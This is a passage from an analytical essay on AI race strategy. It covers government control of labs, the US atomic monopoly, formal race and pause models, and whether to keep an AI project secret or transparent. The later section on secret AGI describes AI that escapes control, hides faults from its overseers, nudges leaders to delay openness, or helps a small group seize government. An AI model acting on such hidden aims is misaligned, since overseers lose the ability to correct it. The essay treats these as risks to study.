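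A separate dispute began on June 12, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it considered the flaw minor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw and that the administration wanted Fable back on the market once the company fixed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026).

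The government soon let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Where regulation ends and control begins

Whoever decides what a project builds next controls it. A regulator can require tests, delay a release or forbid a product, but the company still chooses what to do within those limits. The June order severely restricted Anthropic, but the company kept choosing its own research and its next model. The Pentagon's demand in February came closer to control, because officials wanted to overrule the company on how its technology could be used.

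Regulation can also gradually turn into control. If officials can block any release without giving reasons, companies will start building whatever they think officials want. Anthropic says that the June letter gave no details of the security concern, and that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a fair and transparent process.

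The legal basis for the order is also unclear. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls traditionally cover things that move from one country to another. Anthropic's model weights stayed in the United States, and foreign customers could only use the models.

Owning shares gives a government control only if it has enough votes or a veto over important decisions. The US government has stakes in 41 companies, including 10% of the chipmaker Intel (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Altman has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the government 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). A 5% stake would bring in money but give the government little control over a company.

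Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% levy on AI companies, payable in shares, according to Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* If the shares gave the government half of the votes, it could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority. A much smaller holding could also be powerful. The government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel, for example, lets it veto certain plant closures. A similar veto over an AI company's training runs would give it considerable control.

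Trump told *TIME* that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but firmly rejected nationalising the leading laboratories, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. Ackerman (2026) supports nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own.

The companies might not resist every form of state involvement. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have both asked for more of it, though not for nationalisation. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, suspects that they want to pass their legal liabilities to the state, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). If the owners were willing, a takeover would take less political effort, but taxpayers might have to pay for the lawsuits.

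A government that owns part of an AI company also has a reason to regulate it less strictly. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash therefore recommends small stakes with limited voting rights, held in a separate public fund.

A national AI project doesn't have to involve a takeover. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It proposed long-term contracts with leading companies, which would have stayed privately owned.

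### The American atomic monopoly

Subduing another state brings far greater losses. In the baseline example, even a conquest certain to succeed is worth at most 10.8, so a war is not worth fighting if it is more than about a third as bad as losing to the rival (L = 30). The conqueror also has to hold the country afterwards, or the project may start again.

The best-known state to have such an opportunity was the United States between 1945 and August 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. Some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. In 1946, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that if America were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested several times that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international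 control of atomic energy. In April 1948, Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, told the American ambassador that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany, and threaten to destroy Soviet cities if they refused.

The American government never adopted these ideas, partly because its advantage was smaller than it looked. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948. It had sent most of its wartime army home, while Soviet troops could probably have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949, a committee of American officers that studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities concluded that it would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

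Officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, American intelligence judged mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month.

Many Americans also thought that starting such a war would be wrong. In 1950, President Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. It is hard to say how much these moral objections mattered, because the military case was also weak. A government that expected a quick and nearly bloodless victory might have had fewer scruples.

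### Barring everyone else

Taking over one project leaves all the others running. To be safe for good, the new owner would have to become the singleton described earlier and prevent every later project, everywhere. If ten countries could build such an AI, and each had an independent 95% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all ten would be only about 60%. Stopping them would also get harder as chips improved and a project needed fewer of them.

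In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American proposal to restrict atomic weapons by agreement. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines to processing plants. It would also inspect every country and license safer uses. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

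The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with atomic weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before any system of inspection began. It also refused to give up its veto. In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

The order of the steps created a commitment problem for both sides. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have stopped its work and opened its territory while the United States still had bombs, without being sure that the Americans would ever give them up. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. A better plan might have failed too, because Stalin had made a Soviet bomb an urgent priority in August 1945 and may not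 have been willing to stop.

Barnett and Scher outline a US National Project scenario in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. In their judgement, the risk of misuse by others would be low because few people would have the technology, but the risks of war, loss of control and lasting tyranny would be high. They favour an international halt instead.

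Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, proposes in the online magazine Persuasion that the United States ban superintelligence at home and join other countries in an agreement to prevent it everywhere. Members would deter outsiders from building it through measures such as sanctions and export controls. This avoids one weakness of the Baruch Plan, because no country has a superintelligence that it could keep while the others disarm. But the leading countries would still have more chips and expertise, so they could restart sooner if the agreement collapsed.

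### Could the winner of an AI race conquer cheaply?

Much of the fear of a rival's AI comes from the belief that its owner could easily subdue everyone else. The American atomic monopoly is some evidence against this. The United States had a revolutionary weapon and the world's largest economy, but no easy way to conquer the Soviet Union, because its bombs could destroy cities but not occupy or govern a country.

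An AI might not have the same limits. The United States needed years to build up its arsenal, whereas the owner of an AI can run more copies as soon as it has enough chips. Those copies could help with administration and surveillance during an occupation. The owner's lead might also grow over time, while the American lead was bound to shrink. Gibbons (2026) warns in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and these differences are a good reason to be cautious about such analogies.

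But an AI's owner would still need factories, materials and time to turn better designs into weapons. Barnett and Scher treat getting from a lead in AI to a decisive advantage as a separate challenge, and list how to do it as an open research question. If Fearon is right about nuclear powers, easy conquest is much more plausible against a small country without nuclear weapons. The owner would also have to trust the AI with enough military power to defeat a state, which would make losing control of it more dangerous.

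The belief that conquest is easy can be harmful even if it is wrong. Suppose people come to believe that the winner will rule everyone else, so that L rises from 30 to 90 and a new owner would also gain 90 from an AI that obeyed it. In the earlier example, qH rises from 7.4 to 18.2, and G from 3.4 to 14.2. The maximum value of conquest triples, from 10.8 to 32.4, although the project has not changed.

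A leader that expects to win easily later has little reason to fight now, while its rivals have more reason to act early and less reason to trust its promises. In the 1940s, the calls for preventive war came from the leading country and its ally, because they expected to lose their advantage. If an AI leader's advantage is growing, its weaker rivals are the ones tempted to strike first. A government that boasts about dominating the world through AI therefore makes its own project a more likely target.

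Most of those rivals would be too weak to conquer the leader. They could try sabotage or build their own AI. A country that could do neither might join the expected winner early, while its support was still useful.

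## Starting a competing project

A party that cannot stop the rival or take it over may still be able to build its own AI. This is usually legal and can be popular at home, so it is politically easier than an attack. But it adds a second project that could build a decisive AI, and it gives both projects a reason to hurry.

### Reasons to enter

The most ambitious entrants want to win the race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) traces the American case for racing to the assumption that the first state to build superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. A state that believes this may think that building first is its only protection, and it can start a project for that reason even if the belief is wrong. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first, and Einstein later said he would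 have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

Other entrants only want to avoid depending on the rival. The American order of June 2026 cut foreign companies off from Anthropic's strongest models, although those companies had no part in the dispute. A country with its own model, even a weaker one, could have kept working.

A project can also give its owner bargaining power in later talks. *The IAEA Solution*, a model of technological competition, describes a pact in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. A country with no project has little to offer in such a trade, so it may start one in the hope of a deal.

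Finally, an outsider may start its own project because it thinks it would be more careful than the rival. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should stay well ahead of China, partly because a leader can use some of its lead for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues object that this would work only if China let the United States finish without attacking, and if Washington cared enough about safety to give up part of its lead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much. The rival may also think it is the more careful one, in which case at least one side is mistaken.

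### The payoff of competing

Let b be the cost of the project, w the chance of finishing first if anybody finishes, and W the value of winning. Let x be the chance that somebody attacks the project, and A the damage from that attack. In a race, q is the probability that either side completes a decisive AI, and r is the probability that the completed AI escapes, whoever built it. The payoff of competing is

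**−b − xA + q[(1 − r)(wW − (1 − w)L) − rC].**

If entering leaves q and r unchanged, it is better than ignoring the rival when

**q(1 − r)w(W + L) > b + xA.**

Suppose that the outside party in the baseline example would pay 1 for a project and gain 30 by winning. It has one chance in three of finishing first, and a 5% chance of suffering an attack that does damage of 20. The left side is then 3.6 and the right side 2, so entering looks worthwhile. But the result depends on q and r staying the same:

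| Effect of entering | q | r | Payoff of competing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither probability changes | 20% | 10% | −5.8 |
| Somebody is more likely to finish | 30% | 10% | −7.7 |
| The AI is more likely to escape | 20% | 20% | −7.6 |
| Both | 30% | 20% | −10.4 |

Ignoring the rival has a payoff of −7.4, so either change alone makes entering the worse choice. If both happen, the entrant needs a 54% chance of finishing first to match that payoff.

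A competing project almost unavoidably raises q. One with a 10% chance of success would by itself raise q from 20% to 28%, and the rival may respond by spending more. The rival may not have been racing before. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States had created nearly all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence. They warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely believed.

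Competition raises the chance of escape because each side would rather spend time and staff on getting ahead than on safety work. Competitors also find it harder to share safety research. A careful entrant might still lower the overall chance of escape if the rival is reckless. Suppose the rival's AI has a 40% chance of escaping and the entrant's has a 10% chance. If the entrant has a one-in-three chance of winning, the average risk falls to 30%. If the race then adds ten percentage points to each side's risk, the average returns to 40%.

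The chance of attack, x, depends partly on how well the entrant protects its secrets. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States, in which rivals can keep up with an American project if they can spy on it, but may feel they have to attack it if they cannot.

Entering does less harm when many others are already racing, because one more project hardly changes q or r. If q is 0.7 and r is 0.3, even a one in ten chance of winning is worth about 2.9. But if ten outsiders each reason this way and enter, together they may raise both probabilities a lot.

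### How competition erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up when competing to build the first AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

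A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to every other team, where e now stands for the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0. If e is 1, each team thinks a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

The maximum μ determines how much skill matters. If μ is 10, dropping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, while teams' skill can differ by up to 10. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled, so the least careful one wins.

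The simplest case has n teams that know nothing about anybody's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth es more to it than letting another team win, so it gains εes/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only makes its AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the loss when

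**s = μ/(en),**

or s is 1 if this comes to more than 1. When μ is 2 and enmity is complete, two teams take full precautions. Three teams each choose a safety level of two-thirds, which makes the risk of disaster 33%.

When teams know only their own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one takes risks. With two fully hostile teams and μ = 2, each team sets its safety level at half its capability.

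If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two matters. Suppose two fully hostile teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. The second team has nothing to lose, so it drops all its precautions and scores 1.7. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level at 0.1, which makes the risk of disaster 90%. If the leader had known only its own capability, it would have chosen a safety level of 0.9, and the risk would have been 10%.

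Knowledge has the opposite effect when the gap is wide. If the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the risk is 20% when both teams know this and 55% when each knows only its own. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, with μ at 2, the risks are as follows:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, full enmity** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
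| **Three teams, full enmity** | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| **Two teams, half enmity** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Three teams, half enmity** | 0% | 25% | 32% |

Reducing enmity between teams lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Adding a third team usually raises the risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the extra team makes it less likely that a weak and reckless team will win.

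In this model, a single team has no reason to skimp on safety, so adding a second team creates all of the risk. A real rival working alone could still lose control of its AI by mistake. The model also assumes that the highest score always wins, regardless of luck, and that no disaster is worse than the worst defeat, though later models change both assumptions.

### When information makes a race safer

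*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) mainly adds luck to the earlier model. Two states have capabilities and choose safety levels as before, but a higher score now only makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and 99% when m is 50.

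Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to change the winner. Decisiveness also determines whether a race is safer when the two sides know each other's capabilities. They can compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but both can cut corners if they learn that they are close. In the main numerical example, knowing each other's capabilities is safer than each side knowing only its own when decisiveness, m, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that do not know even their own capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own.

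Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with four cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented much of that race. By contrast, countries such as Argentina and Brazil knew how far they were behind the nuclear powers and chose not to race them.

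In the other two cases, the gap was small. The Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. The United States, which had not been rushing its own satellite programme until then, failed in a test that December and succeeded the next month. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival rushed to match it.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because there is only one for each combination of gap and information. The missile race also differs from the model because its danger came from the large arsenals the United States and the Soviet Union ended up with, whereas the model is about accidents with a new technology.

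The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell whether extra effort would produce a bomb sooner. Scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. Once the estimates narrowed, the United States spent heavily and kept its work secret. It went ahead with the first test in 1945 even though some of its physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

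AI may be going through a similar change. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that excitement about language models could make countries take needless risks, since experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which gives a government more reason to think that a few months' lead would decide the race. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer. Her argument fits best when luck still matters a great deal. An entrant deciding how much of its project to reveal should therefore consider how close the race is and how decisive a lead would be.

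An entrant can also add to the danger without winning. In a second version of the model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to the other. But *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, suggests that a laggard that is not very capable, or that faces only moderate rivalry, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

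### Do self-interested states have to race?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the beliefs that make a race seem necessary are also reasons to avoid it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals may go to war to stop it. An AI strong enough to defeat every army would be disastrous if it escaped, and progress fast enough to outpace every competitor would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the AI obeyed, the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's institutions, so a democracy that won the race might not remain a democracy.

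They therefore compare the choice to a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

Whether racing is better depends on what the other state does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is always better. If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one in nine. Imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. But if mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, p would have to be above one half.

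In another of their examples, the decision to build an AI depends on how likely the rival is to build one. Suppose the United States thinks that an AI it built would have a 10% chance of escaping, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as an escape, it will build its own, because that is the smaller risk. If inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese AI to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

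Researchers at RAND are less optimistic. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between normal development and faster development with fewer precautions. The model assumes that one of them will build AGI and that the other will later benefit from it to some extent. If the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of speed, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

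A later RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. The two economies would grow fastest if both countries cooperated, but each sabotages the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a first strike. Each addition makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which often helps players cooperate in simpler games. Cooperation becomes possible only after Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and systems that do not do what people want.

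*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the most explicit condition for a pause. In its model, two states choose whether to race to superintelligence, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or to pause and make it completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1, and defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is a loss of C, which can be much larger than 1.

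In a race between two equally capable states where luck plays only a small part, a state that races while the other pauses has an 82% chance of winning. That chance is tempting enough to prevent a mutual pause unless C is at least 1.6. When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do so. Above 8.9, a state will pause even if its rival races.

The baseline example does not reach the first threshold, so two evenly matched states with its payoffs would race. With L and W both at 30, winning is 60 better than losing, and an escape, with a loss of 100, is 70 worse than losing. The cost of catastrophe is therefore 70/60, or about 1.2, on the scale used by Roussel and colleagues. A mutual pause would hold only if the loss from an escape were above about 125, and either state would pause alone only if it were above about 560.

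Unequal states can end up in a worse position. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader will pause whatever the other state does if C is above about 1.4, but the laggard will join the pause only if C is above about 3.6. Between these values, the leader stops to make its AI safe and the laggard tries to overtake it. An outside party that starts late is in the laggard's position, so it may have more reason to race than the rival it fears.

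A pause is easier when winning depends more on luck, because cutting corners is less likely to bring victory. Doubling the technological uncertainty in the model lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize for the winner also makes a pause easier.

This model makes a pause unusually attractive, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence, which is certain to be safe. A real moratorium might end without a solution to the control problem, or last so long that nobody gets the benefits. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, citing open letters, opinion polls and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. These show that more people are worried, but a government can sign a declaration and still fear defeat more than catastrophe.

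Much of the disagreement among these models stems from different assumptions about how bad a catastrophe is compared with losing. Armstrong and colleagues assume it is never worse than the worst defeat, so there is always some reason to gamble when rivals are close. Roussel and colleagues remove that limit, and a pause becomes rational once a catastrophe is bad enough. Katzke and Futerman assume that even the winner of a race gains little, which makes restraint attractive from the start. In RAND's 2025 model, somebody builds AGI in any case, so restraint can make it safer but can't prevent it. No experiment can settle which of these assumptions is right.

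### Can a late starter catch up?

The chance of winning, w, depends heavily on money and chips. A company that starts late with enough of both can catch up quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and in 2024 it built a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips in about four months. By February 2025 its Grok 3 model was close to the best available. The chips alone probably cost around $3 billion, and the leading companies have since bought many more.

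Few countries could pay for a serious attempt to win. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American economic output in 1944. The same share today would be more than $100 billion a year for the United States, but only $2 billion for a country with an economy of $500 billion. That $2 billion would not have bought the chips in xAI's first data centre. Large companies can spend more. Roussel and colleagues mention that the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence along with investments of more than $53 billion.

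A well-funded project may still be unable to get chips, because other buyers have already reserved them or export controls block the sale. Connecting a new data centre to the electricity grid can also take years.

Downloading a model with open weights is much cheaper than training one, and the best open models are only months behind the leading released models. An entrant could adapt one to its own language, laws and industries with a small fraction of the computing power needed to train it. But the entrant would still be behind and would depend on somebody else to release the next model.

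An entrant can also copy a stronger model. In distillation, it trains its own model on the stronger one's answers, which saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. Leading companies forbid this but find it hard to prevent. Stealing the weights would close the gap more completely. Spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Katzke and Futerman note that strict protection against theft may drive away good researchers, and that concentrating a project in one secure place makes it easier to attack.

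Copying usually gets an entrant close to the leader but not past it. This may be enough for a country that wants to avoid dependence or have a say in negotiations, but it is a poor way to win a decisive race. Late starters therefore have a better case for a modest project than for trying to finish first. A modest project is also less likely to frighten the rival, as long as the rival can tell it isn't an attempt to win.

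### Proposals to slow the race

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including some who build the leading models, published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law for the leading laboratories. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

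The proposal resembles the option of continuing to develop AI but with more care, which Roussel and colleagues left out of their model. They expect this option to be rational for a state only under very specific conditions. It should suit a state with a comfortable lead, which can use the extra time for safety and still stay ahead.

Trump's adviser David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The complaint is that established companies want rules that protect them from competition. It has some merit, because a large company can more easily afford evaluators and paperwork than a new one can. But a rule can benefit the companies that ask for it and still reduce the danger. A government could also limit the burden on newcomers by applying the rules only to the most capable models.

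Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration and other critics of regulation also say the United States would lose ground to its competitors. The loss would depend on how often the wait applies. If the lead is six months, one 90-day wait uses up half of it, and two use up nearly all of it. Foreign competitors could keep copying released models in the meantime. An American law would not bind them, and a laboratory that had fallen behind would have the most to gain by ignoring the delay.

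A wait long enough for useful safety work may be too long for the leading project to accept alone. A shared rule would avoid this problem because both projects could wait without changing which one was ahead. But each would need a way to know when the other had built a much stronger model.

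## Keeping one's own project secret, opaque or transparent

An outside party that starts its own AI project must decide how much of it to show. Showing more can calm a rival that might otherwise hurry or attack, and it lets outside scientists look for safety problems. But it can help the rival copy the project or find its weak points.

The table compares secret, opaque and transparent projects. The owner of a secret project hides its existence. An opaque project is publicly known, but outsiders cannot see into it, while a transparent project is one they can inspect.

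| | Secret | Public but opaque | Transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of attack** | Low until discovery, then high | Depends on what others guess | Low if others mainly fear the project, higher if they would exploit its weakness |
| **Speed** | No outside demands, but fewer people and no customers | Usually the fastest | Inspections take time, but outsiders contribute ideas |
| **Leakage of methods** | Through spies and departing staff | Also through released models | Highest, unless the owner opens only some of its work |
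| **Outside checks on safety** | None | Whatever the owner allows | Strong |
| **Staff and money** | Hard to attract without a government | Easiest for raising money | Attractive to researchers, less so to investors |
| **Reassuring others** | Impossible, and discovery looks like proof of bad intent | Weak | Strong, if others trust the inspectors |

A project that is hard to copy is usually also hard to check, so no owner can do best on every criterion.

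### Hiding the project

Rivals can't attack or race against a project they don't know about, but once they discover it, the owner may be in more danger than if it had worked in the open. To outsiders, an owner that hid its project for fear of attack looks much like one that hoped to dominate everybody, and it has shown that it is willing to deceive.

Suppose a public project faces a 5% chance of attack, while a secret one has a 40% chance of discovery and, if discovered, a 20% chance of attack. The secret project then faces an 8% chance of attack. At these attack rates, secrecy makes an attack less likely only if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

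The American government kept the Manhattan Project secret from some people much better than from others. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, was on no map, and families arrived under code names. At its peak the project employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Yet officials told only a few congressional leaders what the project's money was for, partly because they feared Congress would stop the project. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

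Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had an unusually destructive new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. Secrecy worked better against Germany. Britain was holding several leading German nuclear physicists when the news of Hiroshima came, and at first some of them refused to believe it.

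A leading AI project is hard to hide while it needs a data centre that satellites can see, but its owner may still hope to hide its progress and methods. Researchers at RAND have defined five levels of security for AI models. The first keeps out hobbyists, and the fifth would have to stop the best state spying organisations, which can have more than 1,000 people and spend years on one operation. The assessments mentioned earlier put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three.

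Model weights are easier to protect than methods. The files are very large, and most researchers don't need direct access to them. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told AI Frontiers that only small groups would therefore have to work under the strictest rules. But researchers can remember a better way to train a model and take it with them when they change jobs.

Serving customers also puts a project's secrets at risk. Nevo said there is no reliable way yet to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its secrets. A secret project avoids this risk by releasing nothing, but then it has no revenue, so it needs funding from a government or a very patient investor.

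Strict security also makes hiring harder. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, and an American security check can take months or years. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers would join a start-up rather than move to rural North Dakota for a government project. The Manhattan Project had less competition for its scientists, and the war gave them a reason to join.

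Long secrecy may also damage the organisation. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that people in secret projects settle technical disputes by political strength because they cannot appeal to outside experts, and that waste and corruption grow unseen. He thought secrecy could still work briefly in an emergency, while people kept the habits of open science. He offered few examples, and some agencies have worked in secret for decades without an obvious decline. For a project that expects to finish an AI in a year or two, slow decay is a smaller risk than an early mistake that no outsider can point out.

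### The case against training AGI in secret

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that this kind of mistake could be fatal. He thought the leaders of a secret AGI project would have good reason to bring in the American president, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. Once the president was involved, nobody with the power to stop the project would be independent of it.

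The few people inside would have to decide whether the AI was trustworthy. Kokotajlo distinguishes faults that an AI lets people correct from faults that lead it to stop people from noticing and correcting them. Once the AI is more capable than its builders and has wide access to their systems, a single fault of the second kind can cause a catastrophe. He compares the problem with rocketry. SpaceX can simulate a launch using well-understood physics and decades of measurements, yet its new rockets have still blown up. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a model will learn. If the AI did obey, the same small group could use it to take over the government.

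Kokotajlo used to believe that openness would only intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that China's government would learn of an American AGI whether or not the American public did.

Under Kokotajlo's proposals, companies would keep the weights secret but publish the scores of their best internal models, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to those models, and publish a safety case, a document arguing that the system is safe enough. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking permission. He estimates that this would put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into checking it.

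The first objection in the comments was that American companies do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so publishing scores and giving access to models could reveal a lot to competitors. It could also help them raise money, show them which research directions work and let them train on a stronger model's answers. Another commenter replied that insiders and investors already mostly know what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

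One commenter also raised the risk of misuse. Companies have been reluctant to give even academics models without safeguards, so giving thousands of people access might seem reckless. The reply was that the company could monitor everyone's use. The commenter agreed that this could work, especially if each researcher had a limited allowance and people checked about one conversation in a thousand.

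A harder objection is that if the most careful companies also guard their secrets best, opening every laboratory would mostly help the reckless ones catch up. Another commenter doubted that publicity would prevent a takeover, because whoever decides the AI's goals, whether the company or the president, would still hold all the power. Kokotajlo accepts that a small group would still make the decisions, but expects that with transparency the group would hear better arguments and find it harder to seize power secretly.

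One comment strengthens his case by adding that an AI with hidden aims would also benefit from secrecy and could encourage leaders who had promised openness to delay it.

Rendall and colleagues think China may not yet be racing for superintelligence. If it isn't, an American announcement could persuade it to start. The safety argument for transparency doesn't depend on whether China is racing, because a project that outsiders can't check is more likely to lose control of its AI in either case.

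### Ambiguity as a deterrent

The leading AI companies run public but opaque projects. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI sell access to their models and publish reports on them, but outsiders cannot see how the companies train them or how good the next models are. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitting that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release the weights of many models, which lets outsiders study the finished models but not those still in training.

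AI research used to be more open. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Commercial competition explains much of the change, but opacity can also serve a strategic purpose.

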